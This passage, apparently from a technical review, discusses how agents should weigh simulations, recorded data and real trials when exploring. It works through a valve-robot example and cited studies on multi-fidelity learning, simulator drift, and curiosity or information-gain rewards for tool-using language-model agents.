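An agent can also compare a simulation with a real trial directly. Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual vs. Real*, applied this to tuning the controller of a moving cart that balances a pole. They modeled the real performance J of a controller setting x as

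J(x) = J_sim(x) + J_err(x)

where J_sim is the simulated performance and J_err is the simulator error. A simulation reduces uncertainty only about the first term, whereas a physical experiment measures the sum. At each step, their algorithm chooses both the setting to test and where to test it, by maximizing

expected reduction in uncertainty about the best setting / effort

The effort was one second for a simulation and 30 seconds for a physical experiment. Marco and colleagues point out that without dividing by effort, the algorithm would always choose the real system, because a physical experiment measures real performance directly. An information-gain bonus can produce the same bias.

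Over ten runs, the algorithm averaged 2.7 physical experiments and 11.9 simulations. A version without the simulator averaged 3.5 physical experiments, so the simulator reduced them by about 23 percent. Counting each simulation as one second, total effort fell by about 12 percent, from 105 to 93 seconds. The bigger benefit was in the final controllers, which were 33 percent better on average. All of them kept the pole balanced, while the version without the simulator failed to find a stable controller in four of ten runs.

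In the valve example, the simulator offers 5.1 bits per unit of cost and the real trial only 0.49, so the robot should start with the simulator. Afterwards, the trial offers 0.30 bits per unit if the prediction was "good" and 0.18 if it was "bad". If repeating the simulation would give the same prediction, the trial now has the higher ratio, however small, so the robot also needs a rule for when to stop. If the robot should spend at most 3 units of cost per bit, the trial must offer at least about 0.33 bits per unit, and it falls short after either prediction.

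Sifaou and Simeone (2025), in *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization*, include the evidence already in hand explicitly. Their method chooses between simulators of different accuracy and cost:

1. Train several candidate policies, each on a different random selection from the recorded data.
2. Assign each candidate a probability of being the best.
3. For each simulator k, estimate I(U; B_k | D)/λ_k. Here U is the identity of the best candidate, B_k is the data that the simulator would produce, D is all the data collected so far, and λ_k is the cost.
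4. Run the simulator with the highest ratio. If that ratio is below 1/√(remaining budget), run the most accurate simulator instead.
5. Update the candidates and their probabilities, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The numerator has the same form as the discounted bonus, with D in place of z. It also concerns only which policy is best, so facts that don't affect that choice add nothing to it. Sifaou and Simeone prove that, under certain assumptions, the average loss per unit of budget shrinks to zero as the budget grows.

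The experiment ran entirely in simulation, using a running robot. The standard simulation stood in for reality, and three versions that used less of the budget per run had 1.25, 2 and 2.75 times normal gravity. The method did better than always using the version that needed the least budget, always using the most accurate one, or dividing the budget equally.

The rule in step 4 would need changing for a real plant. When no source offers enough information per unit of cost, the rule makes the agent use the most accurate source, which in the proof is the real environment. That suits an agent that has to spend its whole budget, but a plant owner would usually prefer the robot to stop experimenting.

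### Fewer real trials, and what the methods were built for

A simulator can reduce the number of real trials needed even when it can't supply the answer. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, trained a robot arm to push a puck. A policy trained to do the task in the simulator failed in all six real trials. They then used the simulator to train policies that explored widely, ran those on the real arm and used the results to teach it the task. This approach succeeded in all six. The idea is that the arm needs precision to push a puck to a goal, but not to touch it in enough different ways to learn how it moves.

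They also prove that the advantage can be exponential. In one class of environments, a robot that explores by adding random variation to its current best actions may need exponentially many real samples. Exploring with policies trained in a simulator can reduce this to a polynomial number, if the simulator is accurate enough and those policies can reach all the relevant situations.

*Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to make each real result more informative. For every real run, the simulator produces a matching run from the same starting point with the same random choices. If the simulated run goes better than the simulator's average, some of the real run's success was probably luck, and the algorithm corrects for it. If the matched results have a correlation of ρ, the best correction reduces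 the variance to 1 − ρ² times its original value.

On a real robot arm, the correlation over whole episodes was about 0.6, which would remove 36 percent of the variance. The arm learned stably with only four real episodes per update. On the hardest simulated task, with the smallest amounts of accurate data, the method matched a standard algorithm that used 16 times as much of it.

These savings don't show that a discounted curiosity bonus would work, because the designers had other aims. The table lists what each method treats as already known when it chooses what to try next.

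| Work | What the method treats as known | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sekar and colleagues | The agent's own earlier data | Curiosity before a task is known |
| McInroe and colleagues | Recorded data | Good use of a few online steps |
| Suryan and colleagues | What the agent learned in less accurate simulators | Fewer real samples |
| Beard and Baheri | Routes to failure already learned | Finding more failures |
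| Marco and colleagues | Earlier simulations and physical experiments | Fewer physical experiments |
| Sifaou and Simeone | Recorded and simulated data | Training within a budget |

Plan2Explore is the only method here built around a curiosity reward, and it has no outside simulator. McInroe and colleagues argue against collecting redundant data, but they avoid it through planning rather than a reward. Sifaou and Simeone come closest to the conditional formula, but they use it to allocate a training budget. None of them proposes reducing a curiosity reward by what an engineer's simulator could supply. This would be a reasonable extension of their work, but it still needs a direct test.

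### When simulation makes real trials more attractive

Using a simulator can sometimes increase an agent's incentive to explore the real world. In *Optimistic Simulated Exploration as an Incentive for Real Exploration*, Danihelka (2009) designed a maze agent that uses simulation to find new places to visit. The agent remembers the last effect of each action and assumes the action will have the same effect in a new place, ignoring any walls it hasn't yet hit there. When it simulates walking through unexplored squares and finds an apparent shortcut to the goal, it raises the estimated value of every square along the way, then goes to check whether the shortcut exists.

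The agent began with a route of 217 steps and had to find the shortest one, which took 203. The table shows how many real steps different versions needed. Depth is the maximum length of an imagined walk.

| Method | Real steps |
|---|---|
| Assume every untried action is excellent | 19,673 |
| Imagined walks, depth 3 | 2,830 |
| Imagined walks, depth 6 | 4,967 |
| Imagined walks, depth 12 | 5,291 |
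| Systematic updating of unexplored squares | 6,372 |

Simulation cut real exploration by 68 to 86 percent compared with an agent that tried almost everything. But a simulator that is too optimistic can still cause unnecessary real trials. In this test, agents that imagined longer walks took more real steps, although the shortest walks carry more risk of missing the best route. If a plant simulator leaves out friction in the valve, it may predict excellent results for one setting after another, and the robot will have to test each setting on the real machine to find that the prediction was wrong.

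Recorded data can have a similar effect. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data*, deliberately use old records to attract an agent to places it has not visited itself. The records show how the environment responds but not what reward the new task would give. Their algorithm, ExPLORe, repeats these steps:

1. Act in the environment and record the reward.
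2. Train a reward model and a random network distillation detector on these new observations only.
3. Go through the old records, and label each one with the predicted reward plus a novelty bonus.
4. Train the policy on both the new observations and the labeled records.

The agent hasn't visited the recorded places itself, so the detector gives them a high bonus and the policy steers the agent towards them. After a visit, the bonus falls and the estimate moves towards the true reward. ExPLORe sped up learning in simulated mazes and robot-hand tasks. It often matched the best earlier method that had access to the rewards missing from the old data.

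This is the reverse of adding the records to the novelty detector, and it makes sense because these records lack the reward. If the valve's logs contain flow rates but no temperatures, the robot can still learn the temperature by repeating a recorded setting. The discount should therefore apply only to the quantities that the logs or simulator supply.

A simulation can also make a real trial more valuable even when the agent is not overly optimistic. With the simulator that is right only 70 percent of the time, a prediction of "good" raises the trial's value from 2.40 to 3.65 units, while the information from the trial stays at about 0.97 bits. A discount measured in bits would not reflect this increase.

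### Problems with calculating the discount

The conditional term requires a joint model of the simulator, the real machine and the connection between them. Marco and colleagues could build one because they were tuning only two numbers. Like Suryan and colleagues, they used Gaussian processes. The time for an update grows with the cube of the number of observations, so an update with ten times as many observations takes about a thousand times as long.

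Large neural networks can handle more data, but their uncertainty estimates may conflict. McInroe and colleagues trained groups of networks to predict different things, such as the next state or the long-run reward, and ranked 2,500 recorded steps by how much the networks in each group disagreed. The correlation between the next-state and long-run-reward rankings was 0.55 in one simulated task but −0.57 in another, where steps with high uncertainty on one measure tended to have low uncertainty on the other. A robot could therefore be directed to quite different trials depending on which measure its designer uses to discount the bonus.

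If the simulated results can already reproduce the trial's outcome by Viteri and colleagues' criterion, the designers can skip the calculation and set the bonus to zero.

The discount should cover only evidence that is worth collecting, which also rules out simulations that are too expensive. In the valve example, running the simulator and stopping is better than going straight to the trial only if the simulation costs less than 1.16 units. Suppose it costs 1.5, perhaps because it needs a large computer for several days. The robot should then skip the simulation and run the trial, which is worth 2.40. If the designers still apply the advance discount, the bonus is only 1.38, and a robot that relies on the bonus alone will skip a worthwhile trial.

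Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, treat the resources needed for simulation as negligible. One version of the 2026 method of Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues divides a fixed budget between accurate and inaccurate data when both take resources to produce. Marco and colleagues note that their algorithm may run too many physical experiments if designers overstate the effort of a simulation, but it will still find the best setting.

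The discount also has to be updated when the simulator changes. If engineers improve the valve simulator from 90 to 99 percent accuracy, the trial's average contribution falls from 0.46 bits to 0.08, and the bonus should fall from 1.38 units to 0.24. With the old discount, the robot would receive almost six times the correct bonus. Real trials can also lower the correct bonus for later trials, because each one reveals something about the simulator's errors, often at nearby settings as well.

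Corrections in the other direction are harder for some novelty detectors. If engineers discover that the simulator leaves out the seal, they can subtract the affected runs from a table of counts, but they may have to retrain a neural network without those runs. Wear on the real plant can also make a simulator less accurate, so the designers may need to reduce the discount even when the software hasn't changed.

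## When the simulator is wrong

Discounting the information a simulator could supply helps only if the robot's estimate of the simulator's reliability is roughly correct. If that estimate is too high, the robot makes the opposite error and undervalues real trials.

### A simulator no better than a coin flip

In the example with two valve settings, A yields 10 units for certain, and B yields 16 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The robot believes that its simulator is right about B 90 percent of the time. Suppose the simulator is actually no better than a coin flip. The robot will then choose B half the time, which yields 6.4 on average, and A the other half. It expects an average of 11.56 units but gets 8.2, less than the 10 it would have got by choosing A with no evidence. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the theorem assumes that an agent interprets its evidence correctly.

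A real trial would now be worth much more than the robot calculates. After a prediction of "good", the trial would raise the expected payoff from 6.4 to 12.4, a gain of 6, but the robot estimates a gain of 1.43. After "bad", the gain would be 2.4, but the robot estimates 0.41. Both estimates are below the trial's cost of 2, so the robot never runs the trial that could show the simulator is wrong. The discounted bonus isn't large enough to justify the trial by itself either, because the designers calculate it from the same 90 percent.

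The table compares four plans after subtracting all costs, including 0.1 for each use of the simulator.

| Plan | Simulator is right 90% of the time | Simulator is a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A at once | 10 | 10 |
| Run the trial at once | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Follow the simulator | 11.46 | 8.1 |
| Run the simulator, then the trial only after "good" | 11.22 | 10.1 |

Running the trial after every "good" prediction yields 0.24 units less per decision than following the simulator if the simulator is as reliable as the robot believes, but 2 units more if the simulator is worthless. Running the trial is therefore the better plan once the chance of a worthless simulator exceeds about 11 percent.

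The robot might also discover the problem by committing to B and seeing it fail 60 percent of the time, when it expected 14. But if the simulator wrongly predicts that B is bad, the robot stays with A, gets its usual 10 units, and sees nothing that contradicts the simulator.

### Drift and lock-in

A simulator can also start out accurate and become wrong later. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, study this problem for an operator with many similar sites, such as a retailer with many stores. The retailer fits a simulator to past sales and uses it to decide how much each store should order. Then demand changes. If a store sells out, the retailer can't tell whether a larger order would have sold too.

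Parikh and colleagues call such a change *drift*. The drift is *hidden* if it makes an action best that the current policy doesn't take. Recalibrating the simulator with new data may not reveal it. In a simple form of recalibration, the estimate for each action in a given state is

estimate = (τ × simulator's value + N × average real result) / (τ + N)

where N is the number of real results for that action, and τ is the number of results that the simulator's value counts for. If N is zero, the estimate is just the simulator's old value, however much data the operator collects about other actions. Parikh and colleagues call this *lock-in*.

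For example, suppose the robot earns 5 units an hour with the valve 40 percent open, and the simulator's value for 70 percent is 4. The plant has since changed, and the true value at 70 percent is now 8. With τ at 10, four real trials averaging 8 would raise the estimate to 5.14, and the robot would switch to 70 percent. But it never runs the first trial, because the initial estimate of 4 is less than the 5 it already earns.

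An agent whose model has more structure can escape lock-in without trying new actions. If engineers know how pump wear affects cooling at every valve opening, readings at 40 percent can correct the prediction for 70 percent. The readings don't have to reveal the exact amount of wear, as long as the same setting is best for every amount consistent with them.

### Four strategies, one budget

When the operator lacks such a model, they can correct the estimate for an untried action only by trying it. Parikh and colleagues estimate the loss from each departure from the current policy by simulating the total reward with and without it. The operator then limits this simulated loss, and the size of the limit determines the strategy.

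| Strategy | Limit on the simulated loss | New data the strategy uses |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the simulator's original policy | Zero | None |
| Passive adaptation | Zero | Results of the actions that the current policy takes |
| Experiment | A fixed budget | Also results of random tests at selected sites during a set period |
| Exploration | None | Also results of other actions at any site, at any time |

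The results of an experiment are also easier to interpret than those of unlimited exploration. In an experiment, the operator decides in advance which sites take part and assigns their actions at random, so the average result of each action is an unbiased estimate for those sites. An exploring strategy chooses actions in response to the data. If it tries large orders mostly at stores that have been selling well, large orders will look more profitable than they are unless the operator corrects for how those stores were chosen.

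An agent with an ordinary exploration bonus belongs in the last row. The bonus can change the agent's actions anywhere, and nothing limits the total loss from the trials it runs.

### The price of finding out

One of the framework's theorems applies when the simulator is still correct, meaning that it gives the true average results and transition probabilities. In that case, no strategy can earn more on average than the policy that is optimal in the simulator, because there is nothing left to learn that could improve a decision.

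If drift is hidden, however, the loss from never trying other actions can grow with the square of the time available. Parikh and colleagues prove this with two actions. Suppose the 70 percent valve opening starts out 1 unit an hour worse than the 40 percent opening and improves by 0.01 units for every hour the robot stays at 40 percent. After 100 hours the two are equal. If the plant runs for 300 hours, a robot that never switches loses 100 units compared with the best fixed plan, which switches after 200 hours. If the plant runs for 500 hours, the loss is 400 units. Doubling the time after the crossover quadruples the loss because the robot misses a larger advantage for longer. Recalibrating more often doesn't help, since the result at 40 percent never changes.

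The robot can't reliably detect such a change without some expected loss. If the change affects only actions that the current policy never takes, data from changed and unchanged plants look alike until the robot tries one of those actions. To detect a real change 80 percent of the time and raise false alarms only 5 percent of the time, the robot must have at least a 75 percent chance of trying an affected action even if nothing has changed. If each try loses at least 2 units in an unchanged plant, the expected loss there is at least 1.5 units.

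A budget limits this loss, but it also limits what the operator can detect. If the budget were 0.1 units at each of four reviews and each try still lost 2 units, a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate could detect a real change at most 25 percent of the time.

The budget applies to a simulated loss. Parikh and colleagues prove that the real expected loss can exceed the simulated one by an amount that depends on the number of tests and the simulator's errors about the tested actions. This is a serious limitation for dangerous trials. If the simulator leaves out the seal, it also misses the loss from a burst seal, so a trial that seems to fit the budget may exceed it. The budget therefore can't replace a separate safety limit.

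They also identify two cases in which an experiment can earn more than passive adaptation. In one, the drift has ended and the existing data lead to the wrong action. In the other, the drift continues and passive adaptation follows it too slowly. If the existing data already determine the best action, an experiment only loses the value given up during its tests.

### A fleet of vending machines

To compare the strategies, Parikh and colleagues simulated 999 vending machines in nine zones for 1,024 days. Each day, the operator chose one of six order quantities for each machine. Demand at a machine could be low, medium or high, and the operator couldn't observe it directly.

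They varied four things:

- How much a mistake costs. In the cheap version, unsold goods stay saleable for four more days. In the expensive version, they last one day and the disposal and storage costs are higher.
- How many machines change. The shift affects either two of the nine zones or all of them.
- How fast demand shifts. Half of the shift takes between about two and 230 days.
- How much of the shift in the two corner zones is visible. A fall in demand shows up in ordinary sales. A rise above the amount the machines stock doesn't.

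When mistakes were cheap, no strategy improved on the simulator's original policy by more than about 4 percent. That policy already stocked the machines nearly full, so larger orders could add little.

The table shows the results when mistakes are expensive, as percentages above or below the value of the original policy. The columns for changed demand give medians over five speeds, with the shift in the corner zones entirely hidden. Tests ran on part of the fleet, and plans were reviewed every 28 days.

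| Strategy | Two zones change | All zones change | Nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive adaptation | +16.0 | +50.9 | +0.7 |
| Exploration with a bonus | −5.4 | +34.8 | −26.4 |
| Exploration by Thompson sampling | −42.4 | +49.7 | −94.7 |
| Experiment | +11.1 | +72.0 | −1.1 |

Thompson sampling is another name for posterior sampling. The bonus strategy works much like the count bonuses described earlier. It performed well when demand changed everywhere but lost more than a quarter of the value when nothing had changed. (The simulator was slightly inaccurate even then, so the small gain from adaptation doesn't contradict the theorem.)

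Passive adaptation did best when only two zones changed. It used a model that estimates the mix of low, medium and high demand, so it could predict the profit from orders that no machine had placed. In the zone where demand rose, the sales data couldn't fully determine the mix, and the closest estimate was 3 percent low, 32 percent medium and 65 percent high, while the true shares were 5, 25 and 70 percent. Both mixes led to the same orders in all 20 possible stock states, so a test there wouldn't have improved the orders. Two of the experiment's three tests were in zones where demand hadn't changed.

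The experiment had its clearest advantage when demand changed everywhere. Across 25 combinations of speed and visibility, one of the experiment's two versions earned the most in 16, and Thompson sampling earned the most in 8, mainly when the shift was slow. But the experiment's lead over adaptation was less general than the medians in the table suggest. With the corner shift hidden, the lead reached 21 percentage points when half of the shift took about 23 days and 10 points when it took about 69 days, but it was at most 5 points at the other three speeds.

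The experiment's lead over adaptation shrank in two further tests. When demand reversed every 256 days, the lead on a fleet of 27 machines fell from 25 points to 2, and with reversals every 128 days it disappeared. The main figures use expected sales. When Parikh and colleagues instead simulated random sales on 27 machines with an earlier version of the experiment, its lead was only 0.8 to 4.5 points, because adaptation no longer got stuck on the wrong policy. The result of an experiment on a few machines can also benefit hundreds of others, while the owner of a single cooling plant has nowhere else to use it.

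Large early losses can also bankrupt the business. In one set of simulations, the operator started with 30 days of average profit, paid a daily fee of 90 percent of average profit, and was declared bankrupt if it spent ten consecutive days in debt. With 27 machines, when demand changed in only two zones, the bonus strategy went bankrupt 86 percent of the time, Thompson sampling 41 percent, the experiment 12 percent and passive adaptation 7 percent. When demand changed everywhere, all four went bankrupt between 20 and 27 percent of the time.

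The simulator was more useful for deciding whether to run a test than for choosing which one. When demand changed everywhere, Parikh and colleagues found that tests picked at random from a list did as well as the tests on it with the highest simulated gain. The median improvement was 72.8 percent for the random tests and 72.0 percent for the simulator-guided ones. When nothing had changed, the random tests lost 3.0 percent, while the simulator-guided tests lost only 1.1 percent because the operator skipped some of them based on the simulator's estimates.

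### Exploring with a simulator whose solution fails

A wrong simulator can still show an agent where to explore. Wagenmaker and colleagues had a robot arm that learned to push a puck after direct transfer from a simulator had failed. They begin with a standard limit on how much reward a simulator's errors can lose. Let ε be the largest difference between the simulator's probability and the real probability of any event at the next step. Over H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, the simulator's best policy loses at most 2H²ε compared with the best real policy. Over 10 steps, the total reward is at most 10. An error of 0.01 limits the loss to 2, but an error of 0.05 limits it only to 10, which guarantees nothing because no policy could lose more.

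The paper then gives an example that resembles a combination lock. The agent chooses between two buttons at each step, and it can only discover the best policy by pressing the first button every time until the last step. The simulator is right about how to get there but wrong about what happens at the end, so the policy that is best in the simulator presses the second button instead. In a lock with 20 steps, an agent that explores by pressing buttons at random would need about 524,000 attempts, on average, to make the 19 correct presses. A policy trained to explore widely in the simulator can reach the last step on the real system almost immediately.

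The general proof requires a very accurate simulator, with an error of at most about six in a million for this 20-step example. At that accuracy, by the formula above, the simulator's best policy would already lose less than 0.005 units. The theorem shows that exploratory policies can remove this small loss without an exponential number of trials, but it doesn't cover the large errors that usually make direct transfer fail.

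The robot experiments are better evidence for that situation. For the puck task, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained 15 exploratory policies for 20 million simulated steps. The reward combined progress on the task with a bonus for behaving differently from the other policies. This bonus is an intrinsic reward, but the agent earned it only in the simulator. The simulator's best policy still failed after further training on the real arm, because it rarely pushed the puck in useful ways.

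They also tested the method between pairs of simulators, with the second standing in for reality. In one task, a robot had to touch a hanging ball with a pair of chopsticks. The policy trained to do this never touched the ball in the second simulator, so it had no successes to learn from. The exploratory policies touched it occasionally, which was enough for learning to start. In a hammering task, direct transfer also led to learning, but it was slower and the final success rate was much lower than with the exploratory policies.

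### Directing real trials to the simulator's errors

The most direct way to test a simulator is to give it and the real machine the same commands and compare the results, as *Physical AI* (2026) recommends. The survey distinguishes a simulator with wrong parameters from one that lacks a mechanism. Engineers can correct a number if a valve has more friction than the simulator assumes, but if the simulator has no seal, they need to add one.

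Some methods choose the real actions expected to be most useful for correcting the simulator's parameters. *ASBI* (2025) trains a network on simulated data to infer the parameters from a result. It then picks the action expected to be most informative, carries it out on the real robot and updates the estimates. But it assumes that the simulator and the real world follow the same equations, so a method like this could measure the valve's friction but wouldn't discover the missing seal.

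Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BioAgent-World*, choose measurements by whether they could change a decision. Their system builds simulations of a laboratory in which a robot handles tubes and liquids. It keeps several candidate models that all fit the observations so far, and tests in each one whether the robot could perform a task. Its rule for choosing the next measurement is

value = (current risk of a wrong decision − expected risk after the measurement) / cost

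Here a decision means accepting or rejecting the simulation for a particular task. For example, the system might be unsure whether a water bath is in its expected position, 8 millimeters to the left of it, or 8 millimeters to the right. The opening leaves 2 millimeters of clearance around the tube, so measuring the bath's position is valuable because a placement that works for one position fails for the other two. If every candidate model predicted that the tube would fit, a more exact measurement would have no value, however many bits it supplied. This formula rewards the value of information per unit of cost, but it misses errors that all the candidate models share.

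Zhang and colleagues approved each simulation only for the tasks and conditions they had tested. They then trained robots on the simulated data and ran 1,320 real trials covering 11 laboratory skills. The robots reached 87 to 92 percent of the success rate of robots trained on equal amounts of real data. This supports the system as a whole, but they have not yet determined how much the choice of measurements contributed to real performance.

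Sometimes the best check is an action that would never be best for the task. Chen (2026), in *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, studies agents that start with recorded data and then act in the real environment. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest ratio of

(expected loss of reward)² / information gained beyond the recorded data

Suppose the logs leave a 5 percent chance that the plant has changed. A short pressure test would settle the question but reduce cooling for an hour. Thompson sampling would never run the test, because it always follows the best policy for one of the two possible plants, and neither policy includes the test. Chen's rule can choose the test if the loss is small enough. Chen found the approach most useful when the recorded data were informative but biased, or when they left an unlikely possibility open. However, the rule can't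 lead the agent to test for a fault that its model excludes.

### How much to trust the simulator

An agent can't determine from the simulator alone how far to trust it. Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, prove a version of this for an agent that uses old data to find the best of several actions in as few new trials as possible. If the agent doesn't know a limit on how biased the old data are, no method can both save trials when the data are accurate and guarantee no extra trials when they are misleading. An agent that stops early because the data look convincing will also be slow to find the best action when the data are convincing but wrong.

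Their algorithm therefore needs a limit on the bias for each action. It calculates one range of plausible values from new trials alone and another from the new trials and old data combined, allowing for the old data's bias, then uses the tighter limits. Suppose setting A earns 5 units an hour and the simulator predicts 4 for setting B. If tests show that the simulator is off by at most 0.5 for settings like B, B earns at most 4.5 and the robot needs no trial. If the error could be 2, B might earn 6, and a trial could be worthwhile. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) also measures a model's error before relying on it, but it compares an approximate mathematical model with a detailed simulator. It then designs a controller that works in the simulator, with a wheeled robot and a pendulum as examples. Engineers would still need real measurements to learn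 how much the simulator differs from the real machine.

For the valve robot, a reasonable rule is to discount a trial by the simulator's tested reliability at that action, and to reserve a limited budget for checking it:

1. Record how often the simulator's predictions have matched real results, separately for each range of valve openings.
2. Where there are few or no comparisons, assume a cautious reliability instead of the simulator's overall average.
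3. Set a budget for checks. Choose some of the settings at random within the safety limits, including ones that the simulator predicts will do badly.
4. Update the reliability after each check, and give less weight to old checks and to those made before a repair or other change.

Suppose the simulator has been right 95 percent of the time at openings near 40 percent, but nobody has tested it above 60 percent. The designers might treat every reliability there between 50 and 100 percent as equally likely, which gives an average of 75 percent. In the example with settings A and B, a trial would then be worth 3.33 units after a prediction of "good" and 1.09 after "bad". If a trial uses up 2 units, the robot should run it only after "good".

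Suppose the designers spend 10 units checking five randomly chosen settings in that range. If all five predictions are correct, the average reliability rises to 86 percent, which is just enough for the robot to stop running trials after "good" predictions. If one of the five is wrong, the average stays at about 75 percent and the robot should continue running them. Either way, the checks on settings that the simulator rejected give the robot a chance to escape lock-in.

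The same rule works for a count bonus. Earlier, any number of simulated runs counted for at most four real readings because the simulator's temperature error had a standard deviation of 0.25 degrees. If that figure comes from tests at 40 percent open, and the designers think the error at 70 percent could be around 1 degree, the simulated runs at 70 percent should count for at most a quarter of a real reading. The bonus for a first real trial there would then be about four times as large. It should fall as real checks show that the simulator is accurate at that setting.

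## Curiosity rewards in language-model agents

Most AI agents in use in 2026 are language models, programs trained to predict text, and they act by *calling tools*. The model writes a command, and other software runs it and adds the result to the *context*, the text that the model reads before its next step. A call might search the web, run code, edit a file or send an email. Emailing a customer to see how they react is a real trial, while a web search is more like reading the plant's logs. Evidence is easier to get when the model can recall it from training, find it in its context or work it out by further reasoning.

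A language-model agent may seem curious because its designers rewarded unusual behavior in training or rewarded each tool call for the information it returned. It may also have picked up curious-seeming habits from its training text, without any curiosity reward.

### Rewarding unusual answers

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, added a curiosity bonus to the training of models that solve mathematics problems. It measures how improbable the model found its own answer:

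B = −(1/T) Σ_t log π(o_t | q, o_<t)

Here q is the question, o_1 to o_T are the words or word pieces of the answer, and π is the probability that the model gave to each one. The full reward is

reward = r + ω × min( |r|/κ, αB )

where r is the reward for correctness, α and ω set the scale, and κ limits the bonus. Suppose κ is 3, ω is 1, and a wrong answer earns −1. However strange the answer, the bonus can then raise its reward only to −0.67. The method improved scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by about 3 points.

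This bonus rewards novelty only in the model's own text. The model takes no outside action, so the bonus can't lead it to overvalue a real-world trial, and there are no extra actions to count.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* applies a novelty bonus to an agent that looks up paragraphs to answer questions. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), the reward is

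R = R_task + 0.1 × R_explore

where R_explore is 1 if no other run in the same training batch retrieved the same set of paragraphs, and 0 otherwise. An agent could earn this bonus by adding one irrelevant paragraph to its set. The formula doesn't check whether the paragraph helped or whether the model already knew the answer. In the experiment, an agent trained without the bonus expanded its abilities more. However, a hardware conflict stopped the bonus run after 700 of 1,000 steps, so the comparison is weak.

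### Penalizing repeated observations

A curiosity reward can also reduce needless actions. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, give no reward for novelty but subtract a penalty for its absence:

intrinsic reward = −γ if the new observation repeats an earlier one in the same episode, otherwise 0

They set γ to 1/40 of the reward for success. The total cannot exceed zero, so the agent gains nothing by looking for new sights after finishing its task.

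They trained a small language model, with and without the penalty, on simulated household tasks such as finding and cleaning a knife. The table shows the results for 128 test episodes in familiar scenes.

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeated an earlier observation | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Moves to a place already visited | 68.6% | 41.3% |
| Information-gathering actions that revealed something new | 43.5% | 67.4% |
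| Different places visited | 4.68 | 6.17 |
| Episodes in which the agent saw the target object | 76.6% | 87.5% |

The penalized agent explored more places and wasted fewer steps. After longer training, it needed an average of 22 steps per episode, compared with 32 for an agent trained by an existing method. The benefit was much smaller in a simulated online shop, where the share of repetitive actions fell from 43 to 41 percent.

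The penalty doesn't compare an action with what the model could have worked out by reasoning. It also depends on exact text matching, which works in these simulations because they describe the same situation in the same words. If each message contained the current time, every observation would count as new. Dupty and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or free-form observations need a better measure of similarity. In a real plant, the penalty could also discourage useful repeat checks, such as confirming every hour that a seal isn't leaking.

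### Rewarding the information from each tool call

Other researchers reward a search for bringing the model closer to the right answer. One such method, IGPO, scores the context h by the probability that the model gives to the correct answer a, averaged over its L word pieces:

s(h) = exp[ (1/L) Σ_j log π(a_j | h, a_<j) ]

information gain of a turn = s(after the turn) − s(before the turn)

In *A²TGPO* (2026), the agent receives this gain as a reward after every turn except the last, which is rewarded for the final answer. If a search raises the score from 0.2 to 0.7, the agent earns 0.5. Repeating the search would probably earn about zero. Random numbers and irrelevant facts should also earn little, because they don't make the correct answer more likely. This is an advantage over the information-gain bonuses described earlier, which reward any reduction in uncertainty. But designers must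 know the correct answer during training, which rules out many open-ended tasks.

The gain from a search is measured against how likely the model was to give the right answer immediately, using the information already in context. The search therefore gets credit even if the model could have worked out the answer with another minute of reasoning.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, use the same quantity to help decide which partial searches the agent continues during training, rather than adding it to the reward for completed runs that reach an answer. Across five sets of questions, their agent averaged 1.53 tool calls per question, compared with 1.77 for IGPO, and answered more accurately. A third method, which branches at random and rewards only the final answer, averaged 1.69. IGPO made more calls than this method on three sets and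 fewer on two, so the figures don't show that rewarding information gain causes extra searches. They also don't show how many of the calls were unnecessary.

Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, rewards an agent for each document it reads:

reward = log p_ref(answer | question, documents 1 to t) − log p_ref(answer | question, documents 1 to t − 1)

Here p_ref is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to the correct answer. The formula accounts for documents the agent has already read but not for what it has learned since training began, so a document can keep earning a reward for a fact the agent now remembers. Dou also subtracts 2 points if the agent answers without reading anything, while a perfect answer earns 1. This makes sense for teaching an agent to use evidence, but it also punishes an agent that already knows the answer. The trained agent read at least one document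 in 99.6 percent of test runs, up from 92 percent before training, and its answer score rose from 0.252 to 0.518 out of 1.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, come closer to measuring a call's marginal value. Their agent answers questions about images and can run code to crop or enlarge them. During training, it has to give a provisional answer after some reasoning but before the tool call, and another afterwards. The credit is

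Δ = r(answer after the call) − r(answer before the call)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A call that corrects a mistake earns 2, one that spoils a correct answer gets −2, and one that leaves the result unchanged gets zero. This includes calls that merely confirm what the agent had already worked out.

On all five tests that measured speed, the agent was faster and more accurate than five similar agents. On one of them, it took 2.3 seconds per question, compared with 3.6 for the next most accurate agent. Feng and colleagues attribute the speed to fewer tool calls, but speed measures tool calls only indirectly. Their method also doesn't penalize a call that fails to help with a difficult question, because they want the agent to keep trying. That is reasonable when the tool crops a picture, but if it moved a real valve, the formula would leave out the wear and the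 risk.

### Needless calls without a curiosity reward

Language-model agents often make unnecessary tool calls, but the documented cases have causes other than curiosity rewards. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that one model made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks under its default instructions. Prompts that discouraged tool use also led agents to make fewer of the calls they needed on hard tasks.

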